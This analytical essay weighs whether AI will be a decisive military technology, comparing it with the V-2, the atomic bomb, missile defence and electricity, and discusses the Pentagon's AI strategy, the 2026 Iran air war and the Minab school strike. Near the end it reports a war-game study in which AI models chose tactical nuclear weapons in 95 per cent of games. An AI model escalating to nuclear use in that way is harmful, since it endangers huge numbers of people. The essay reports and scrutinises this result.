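China's actions are better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than its publications are. A national sprint for AGI would need an enormous amount of computing power in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to concentrate it. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought a small lead would decide who ruled the world. They could be keeping better models secret, but they would still need chips to train them.

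China's lower spending on AI may be partly a result of American export controls, in which case it does not show how much China would spend if it could buy all the chips it wanted. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised only about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, an American supporter of export controls quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

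Other evidence also suggests that China is competing for the frontier. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, including in military uses, and the government has never renounced it. Chinese authorities have also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that they see AI knowledge as a national asset. A separate Lowy Institute essay describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones and well placed to follow closely if an American company achieves superintelligence.

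The best argument for taking China seriously is that it could become a capable rival to the United States even if its government never thought of itself as racing. If AGI develops gradually out of commercial models, a country whose companies are a few months behind the leaders could reach it soon after them without ordering a crash programme.

Chinese companies are competing seriously to build advanced models. People often confuse this with a sprint by the Chinese state towards AGI in order to dominate the world, but there is no good public evidence of such a sprint. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that an AGI race has begun, but two of them wrote that paper as well, so the agreement adds less support than it seems to. Much of the remaining case comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and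 his collaborators, although Transformer also quotes several independent China specialists with similar views.

By describing AI as a race, American officials could also help to bring one about. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the United States published its action plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line had made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China, though this is one person's remark.

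### What the race framing displaces

The effect on regulation is the easiest to document because opponents of regulation have openly cited competition with China. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States must put beating China ahead of regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found that politicians in both parties accept that regulation must not hold the country back in the race.

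It is much harder to prove that this argument changed any particular decision. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, but his published reasons were mainly about which models it covered. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sacks, the AI czar, said it showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and he did so on the day the model came out, so the model cannot have been his reason.

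Hegseth's memorandum is better evidence of a trade-off because it contains orders. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the Pentagon must eliminate when they slow experiments and deployment. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (By "alignment" he may have meant agreement within the bureaucracy rather than an AI's faithfulness to its users' intentions, but either way he was choosing speed over checking.) The orders show what he wanted to give up, but not which tests the Pentagon has skipped or whether anyone has been harmed as a result.

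There is less evidence that AI has displaced conventional weapons. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for 2024 would have paid for about 900 of the $2 million missiles that the navy fired at Houthi drones. That many missiles would be useful, but the money might not have gone to them, and factories might not have been able to make them quickly. Spending on autonomous systems is large enough to matter more, but drones are weapons too, and they may be a better purchase than the weapons they replace.

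Hegseth did order one change that could take money from other activities. The Pentagon's cost analysts must review any exercise or experiment that does not make meaningful use of AI and consider changing its funding. An infantry commander who needs to practise fighting after an enemy has jammed every network might have to justify that exercise. It is still unclear whether the analysts have cut anything useful.

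Wider adoption is the least convincing item on the list, because the race framing has given officials another reason to use AI sooner. Trump's action plan and the Pentagon's strategy both promote adoption. A government that put all its effort into AGI might still neglect ordinary uses of AI in hospitals and offices, and some critics think American companies have neglected them while China concentrates on adoption.

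Cooperation with China has probably suffered more. The international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put a leading Beijing AI laboratory on a trade blacklist. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Even so, the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI at the time.

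### The case for spending more

The danger may be that governments spend too little on AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Hegseth made the same complaint in January 2026, contrasting America's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

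Good evidence supports Michael's view. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes AI that helps satellites detect missile launches earlier and track them for longer, and AI that identifies enemy radars faster than older equipment can. Another system monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft for signs of failure, so that mechanics can replace them before they break. These uses are much less exciting than superintelligence, but they are already useful. Both sides in Ukraine are also rapidly deploying drones that use AI, and an army that waited for perfect evidence before adopting such technology would suffer losses in the meantime.

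A government does not need to believe that AI will be decisive to approve spending on this scale. If AI added 0.5 per cent to the value of the Pentagon's $384 billion equipment budget for 2026, the gain would be about $1.9 billion, slightly more than the whole AI request for 2024. GPS was a similar programme, and its critics in the 1970s were wrong about it.

But this argument supports spending money on AI, not testing it less. Lin also describes a target-recognition system that marked a tree with the same box it had just put around a person. A security system meant to recognise human movement missed a squad of marines who hid under cardboard boxes, carried a small tree in front of them, or somersaulted for more than 1,000 feet. A realistic trial found those faults before an enemy did.

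The case for spending more on useful tools does not justify a crash programme for AGI. Supporters of such a programme would have to show that a government project would reach AGI sooner than private companies, and that arriving a little earlier would be worth the extra danger. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether there is a finish line that would give the winner a permanent advantage.

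### Testing the safeguards on the Pentagon's strategy

Haydn Belfield drew three lessons for AI from the atomic bomb and the missile gap. He advises people to make sure they are actually in a race, to be careful when others insist on secrecy, and not to let experts give up their power too easily. For managing programmes, Lin recommends independent technical reviews, funding in stages that depend on results, and more experiments by the people who will use the equipment. Hegseth's strategy is a good case for testing both sets of advice because it is recent and mostly public.

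The strategy follows Belfield's first lesson poorly. In the public part of his memorandum, Hegseth declared a race without naming China or estimating what any rival could do. He wrote that the United States was already ahead, as Dornberger had said of Germany, and that the race would continue "for the foreseeable future". Nothing his staff learned about China would therefore be grounds for slowing down. Belfield suggests looking for leading researchers who stop publishing, large new computing centres and changes in government spending. The Pentagon could ask its intelligence agencies for a yearly report on these signs and adjust its deadlines accordingly.

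Secrecy is a smaller problem here than it was with the missile-gap estimates, because the main strategy is public and the Pentagon is mainly using commercial models that outside researchers can examine. Hegseth did put some projects in classified annexes, which may also contain the missing intelligence about rivals.

Belfield's advice to experts is the hardest to apply. He points out that an AGI project, like the Manhattan Project, would need willing scientists. But Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days and to use models without restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, which weakens companies' power to set conditions. A defender of the order would say that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how to use weapons, and Gibbons's worry about a few powerful company heads partly supports that view. Experts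 can also be wrong. Szilard and the members of the Gaither panel helped to start the alarms that Belfield regrets.

The strategy follows Lin's advice about staging more closely. Each of the seven projects has a single leader and had to produce a first demonstration for its users within six months. Officials are supposed to use measured results to decide whether to continue funding. This is far better than building a factory years before the first successful flight, as the German army did.

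It also does fairly well on local experiment. Lin estimates that less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for developing and buying equipment goes to innovation led by the units that will use it. Hegseth wants small teams to compete and to get feedback from operators within days. But he also told every military department and combatant command to choose at least three projects to follow his seven, and put exercises that don't use AI under review. This gives a unit a reason not to report that an AI tool is useless, although getting such reports is much of the point of experimenting.

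The strategy most clearly lacks independent review. Hegseth wants to measure how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, and the officials running the projects will report the results each month. These measures could miss a serious fault. In a test that Lin describes, a Pentagon system had learned to recognise missiles from images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. Usage figures would not have exposed this, because people would have had little reason to stop using a system that reported such high confidence.

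## Judging a new claim of decisive advantage by the old cases

The cases from the bomber to the rail gun suggest what a government should ask before it spends money on the belief that AI will be decisive. They cannot show how often such claims about technology have been right, and AI differs from most of the earlier technologies in important ways.

### The selection problem

These cases are not a random sample. Writers keep returning to the V-2 and the Strategic Defense Initiative because both cost a great deal and failed conspicuously, while weapons that failed cheaply are soon forgotten. Lin remarks in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that we hear little today about innovations that experience showed were not worth the trouble. Successes are also overlooked, because they come to look obvious. Auditors criticised GPS in 1977, but few people now think of it as a risky investment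 that succeeded.

Suppose governments bought 100 weapons that someone had called decisive, and half of them proved decisive. An author writing about military folly might remember 20 of the failures and 5 of the successes, and report a failure rate of 80 per cent. An author writing about great innovations might remember 40 successes and 10 failures, and report 20 per cent. Each rate would be 30 percentage points off the true one, even though both lists were accurate.

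Real lists have gaps this large. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) mentions a systematic review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that leaves out electricity. Gray lists inventions that people expected to end war, including TNT, the machine gun, the bomber, nuclear weapons and the internet. His list is a good reason to distrust predictions that an invention will end war, but it includes only inventions that attracted such predictions, so we can't learn anything from it about new weapons in general.

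A fair estimate would need a list of predictions made before the results were known. One candidate is the annual plans that the Pentagon published from 1989 to 1992, which named twenty technologies as critical to the long-term superiority of American weapons. "Critical" is a weaker claim than "decisive", but we would still learn more from scoring those predictions than from another catalogue of wonder weapons. The predictions might score poorly. In their separate work on strategic assets, Ding and Dafoe describe consistent missteps in American efforts to identify strategic technologies during the rivalry with Japan in that period.

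The old cases are better evidence of how military investments go wrong than of how often they do. The V-2 files prove that a state can put a weapon ahead of all its other armaments without establishing that it is worth the cost, and they would prove this even if every other weapon in history had been worth its cost.

### Measuring what weapons decide

Another approach is to count how often weapons have decided battles or wars. *War-Winning Weapons* (Raudzens 1990, *Journal of Military History*) addresses this problem, described in its subtitle as the measurement of technological determinism. Here the term means the belief that technology determines who wins.

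To know whether a weapon decided a battle, we would have to see the same armies fight without it. Since we can't, researchers usually collect many battles and check whether the side with better weapons won more often than its numbers, leadership and position would predict. Statistical work of this kind has found that superior numbers stayed crucial to success in battle despite progress in weapons, and that leadership, morale and surprise stayed important.

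Those results should make us doubt that weapons alone usually decide who wins, but the method would miss some important effects. If both sides adopt a weapon quickly, it may transform every battle without changing who wins. Rich states also tend to have better weapons and more of everything else, so the effect of the weapons is hard to isolate. Counting historians' verdicts instead would bring in their assumptions. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into explaining events by technology without noticing.

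Counting battles won is least reliable for judging weapons that prevent battles. *Technology and War* (1997) credits nuclear weapons with the sharp fall in deaths from war in the second half of the twentieth century. That claim is hard to prove, but if it is even partly right, the most important weapon of the century would barely appear in a count of battles won.

### Electricity is a better comparison than the V-2

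The V-2's only use was to carry a tonne of explosive about 200 miles. AI can read satellite photographs, schedule repairs, write software and fly a drone. Economists call such a technology general-purpose, meaning that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs other inventions and new ways of working before it delivers its full benefits. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the standard examples.

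Electricity shows why the last condition takes so long to meet. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit. The first practical dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

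Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces follow the same pattern. Electricity gave them searchlights, telephones, radio, better control of naval guns and motors for submarines. None of these alone accounts for most of its value. Electricity also let factories make far more weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Adoption was slow even where the benefits seem obvious now. British warships carried radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

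Writers in the 1880s and 1890s predicted electric rays that would destroy armies, and Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, thought a machine that could do so at the flip of a switch would bring world peace. Yet even Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s, false rumours that Germany had a death ray led the British Air Ministry to consult Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely, but helped to start British radar by pointing to the "difficult, but less unpromising" problem of detecting aircraft by radio.

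A general-purpose technology might also give its leaders a more durable advantage than a weapon does. Ding and Dafoe think AI is more likely to widen the gaps between armies than to narrow them, because an army needs a whole economy's worth of engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to exploit such a technology. Other scholars expect the gaps to narrow, because commercial technology spreads easily. Ding and Dafoe's main example is Russia, whose navy jammed Japanese radio in 1904 and whose electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders from badly protected messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

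Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain its weakness in electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, and found Russia much closer to Britain. This helps their argument, but Russian submarines also relied on German engines, and the comparison still rests on two countries and one technology. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case supports only limited generalisation.

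If AI resembles electricity, a country should care more about having many competent AI engineers than a few brilliant ones, and expect the benefits to come through hundreds of small improvements. A lead might last for decades without being decisive. Germany lost both world wars even though its industry adopted electric power at about the same rate as American industry.

### Would AI take as long as electricity?

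Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might take until around the 2050s. Their main warning is that strategists often confuse rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armies. They wrote before the current generation of models, but this warning does not depend on how good the models are.

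There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that new general-purpose technologies are taking less time to raise productivity. Electrification required generators, cables and rebuilt factories, whereas much AI runs on computers and networks that armies already own. AI may also do some of the adapting itself, since it can write the software that connects it to an old weapon or train the people who will use it. A superintelligence that could invent its own applications and run the factories would remove most of the causes of delay that Ding and Dafoe describe. This possibility is the best reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, but it depends on the same forecasts of acceleration as the rest of the case for decisive AI.

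The United States was already using AI to help choose bombing targets by early 2026, but this early use does not mean that the transformation is nearly complete. Navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War, only a few years after the first British warships received it, yet most armed forces then took decades to exploit it properly. However capable AI is, senior officers may resist it for the same reasons that ship's captains resisted radio, though an army that is losing a war will probably resist less.

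### AI's military record so far

Lin counts several AI systems as successes, including ones for missile warning, radar identification and aircraft maintenance, and GAMECHANGER, which searches thousands of Pentagon policy documents. None of them is a weapon, and an insurance company could use a system like GAMECHANGER.

Most of the failures Lin describes involve AI in situations its training did not cover. The most worrying is the missile-recognition system that was usually wrong but reported 90 per cent confidence. An officer who believed that figure and approved 100 of its identifications would expect about 10 mistakes and get about 75. A system that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence estimates are accurate, because people then know what to check, but this system's stated confidence gave them a reason not to check.

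The air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put AI to a much larger test. American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, drone and satellite pictures and intercepted communications on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system can also rank targets, propose which unit should attack them and with what, and draw up a new list once damage reports arrive. The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. An expert told Fortune (2026) that getting from intelligence to a bombing mission could take up to six months in the Second World War and Vietnam, and that AI has greatly shortened this.

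The defence analyst John Arquilla thinks the campaign failed anyway. In his Noema essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he argues that air force generals hope AI will finally let bombing win wars without much help from armies, and that the attacks on Iran show it will not. He blames an obsession with speed. The air force wants to be able to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. The actual rate in the opening weeks was about 500 a day, or just under three minutes each.

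The last figure, which divides the day by the number of strikes, does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because people can examine many at once. If fifty teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had more than two hours per target. Planners had also presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.

Other evidence supports Arquilla's verdict on the campaign as a whole. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, which covers events up to early August, calls the bombing tactically impressive and says the Americans could fly over Iran with little opposition. Yet after five months Iran had not complied with American demands, and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed to shipping. An air strike killed the country's supreme leader on the first night, and his son, considered at least as hardline, took over. It also notes that Washington kept changing its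 aims, and cautions against crediting or blaming air power alone when a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy were also under way.

The war is good evidence that faster targeting does not make up for the lack of a political strategy. It is weaker evidence about AI, since nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone without AI. AI may have made the bombing more effective at destroying things, but that may not have been what the United States needed.

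### The school at Minab

The worst single incident of the war shows how hard it is to attribute a failure to AI. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing 150 people according to Arquilla and more than 170 according to Klare, most of them children. Arquilla calls it a "terrible man-machine failure" in which AI used data from before the school opened and nobody checked recent satellite pictures.

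The reported findings put more of the blame on people. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary military investigation, officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. But Klare's account of the preliminary assessment says the building had been on an AI-generated target list that people did not supervise adequately, though Klare considers AI's role unclear. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the targeting software had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

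If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem and the people in charge were too rushed to act on it. Arquilla would then be wrong about the software but right about the obsession with speed. The officials who blamed human error have an interest in protecting a system they want to keep using, so their word doesn't settle the matter. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike.

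### Where AI has done better

Arquilla is much more enthusiastic about AI outside strategic bombing. In Ukraine, one person may now guide several drones towards the battle and pick out targets, then let AI fly the final attack, which it can do even after Russian jamming has cut the radio link. He reports good results from AI in predicting repairs and managing supplies, and recalls that in 2020 an AI beat an experienced American fighter pilot in all five simulated dogfights.

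A simulator is very different from a war, and it is hard to know how much of Ukraine's resistance is due to AI rather than to cheap drones in general. Still, AI has done best at narrow jobs where users quickly find out whether it worked. It has done worse in simulated crises. Arquilla cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which AI models played 21 war games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. He concludes that AI has no moral horror of nuclear war. The models may just have been playing a game in which nobody could die, but a government would be foolish to rely on that explanation.

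All this fits the electricity comparison fairly well, because the improvements are real and spread across many activities, and none has come close to deciding a war by itself. We can learn much less from it about superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any system used in these wars.

### Six questions to ask

The old cases suggest six questions for anyone who says that a technology will be decisive.

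1. By what steps would it win? Dornberger promised panic, but could not explain why a few thousand tonnes of explosive would cause it when German bombers had failed to.
2. What will the rival do in response, and what will that cost? American officials did not take this seriously enough when they deployed multiple warheads.
3. Will the lead last long enough to use? The United States had a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb and spent much of it with very few bombs.
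4. How would military success produce the political result? Iran is the latest country to absorb heavy bombing without giving in.
5. What does the person making the claim stand to gain, and has anyone without that interest checked it?
6. What test could prove the claim wrong, and can we run it before spending most of the money?

A fair answer to these questions uses only what people could have known when they made the decision. The table gives such answers for the V-2 in August 1941, when Dornberger and von Braun met Hitler; the atomic bomb in June 1942, when Roosevelt approved the large plants; the Strategic Defense Initiative in the years after Reagan's 1983 speech; and superintelligence at the end of 2026.

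| Question | V-2, 1941 | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Strategic Defense Initiative, 1980s | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to victory | Terror would break British morale, though the bombing of 1940–41 had not | One bomb could wreck a city, according to calculations others could check | Stop nearly all Soviet missiles, using technology that did not yet exist | Faster research, then new weapons, then defeat of nuclear retaliation; only the first has much evidence |
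| Rival's response | No defence in flight | Shoot down the bomber, or build a bomb too | Decoys and extra warheads, probably cheaper than the defence | Copy it, sabotage it, or protect more nuclear weapons |
| Length of lead | Probably long, since no rival was close | Unknown; Germany might have been ahead | Short, if decoys were cheap | Months, judging by public models |
| Political result | Britain makes peace, for no clear reason | Plausible in a war already under way; unclear afterwards | Freedom from nuclear threats, but only if the shield was nearly perfect | Stop rival AI projects, if the winner can find them |
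| Claimant's interest | Army officers needed priority for their own programme | Scientists feared Hitler, and several had fled him | Officials and contractors depended on the budget | AI companies want contracts and favourable rules, though some believers have little to gain |
| Test that could fail | Flights could test the rocket, but not its effect on morale | A chain reaction, achieved before most of the spending | Nitze's cost test, which the programme never showed it could pass | Research speed is measurable; a disarming strike cannot be rehearsed |

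A claim that fails on the first question can fail altogether, however well it does on the others, so adding up the good answers would be a mistake. Nobody could shoot down the V-2, so it does better than the atomic bomb on the question of the rival's response, but it did so little damage that this hardly mattered.

Among the old cases, advocates of the atomic bomb had the best answers on how the weapon would work and how to test it, but weak ones on how long the lead would last and what it would achieve politically after the war. Events roughly followed that pattern. The bomb was as powerful as its builders hoped, but the monopoly brought less control over Stalin than some Americans expected.

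The answers for superintelligence are mixed. As with the bomb in 1942, people can test an early step in the argument cheaply, by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. As with missile defence, the rival has several possible replies, and nobody has shown that they would cost more than the advantage they cancel. Believers are right that rapid enough acceleration would change the answers about the rival's response and the length of the lead, so a government could write down in advance how much acceleration would change its policy. Even at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal only five years of progress at the old pace, well short of the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If METR's measurements stayed near the twofold speed-up it found in October 2026, the case for a crash programme would weaken, and if they rose past tenfold, it would get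 much stronger.

Answers about a claimant's interest deserve the least weight. Refugee physicists had mostly honourable motives and were wrong about the German bomb, while a company that profits from fear of China may be right about AI. A claimant's interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it can't replace that evidence.

These questions come from the same cases that fill most of the table, so it proves little that they separate the V-2 from the atomic bomb. Electricity is a better check because nobody designed the questions with it in mind. A government using them in 1890 would have rejected the electric death ray, since its promoters could not explain how it would work or offer a test. But nobody would have applied the questions to the telephone or the electric motor, because hardly anyone claimed that those would win a war. The questions can help a government avoid paying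 for a false promise, but it would need some other way to notice a valuable technology that nobody has called decisive.
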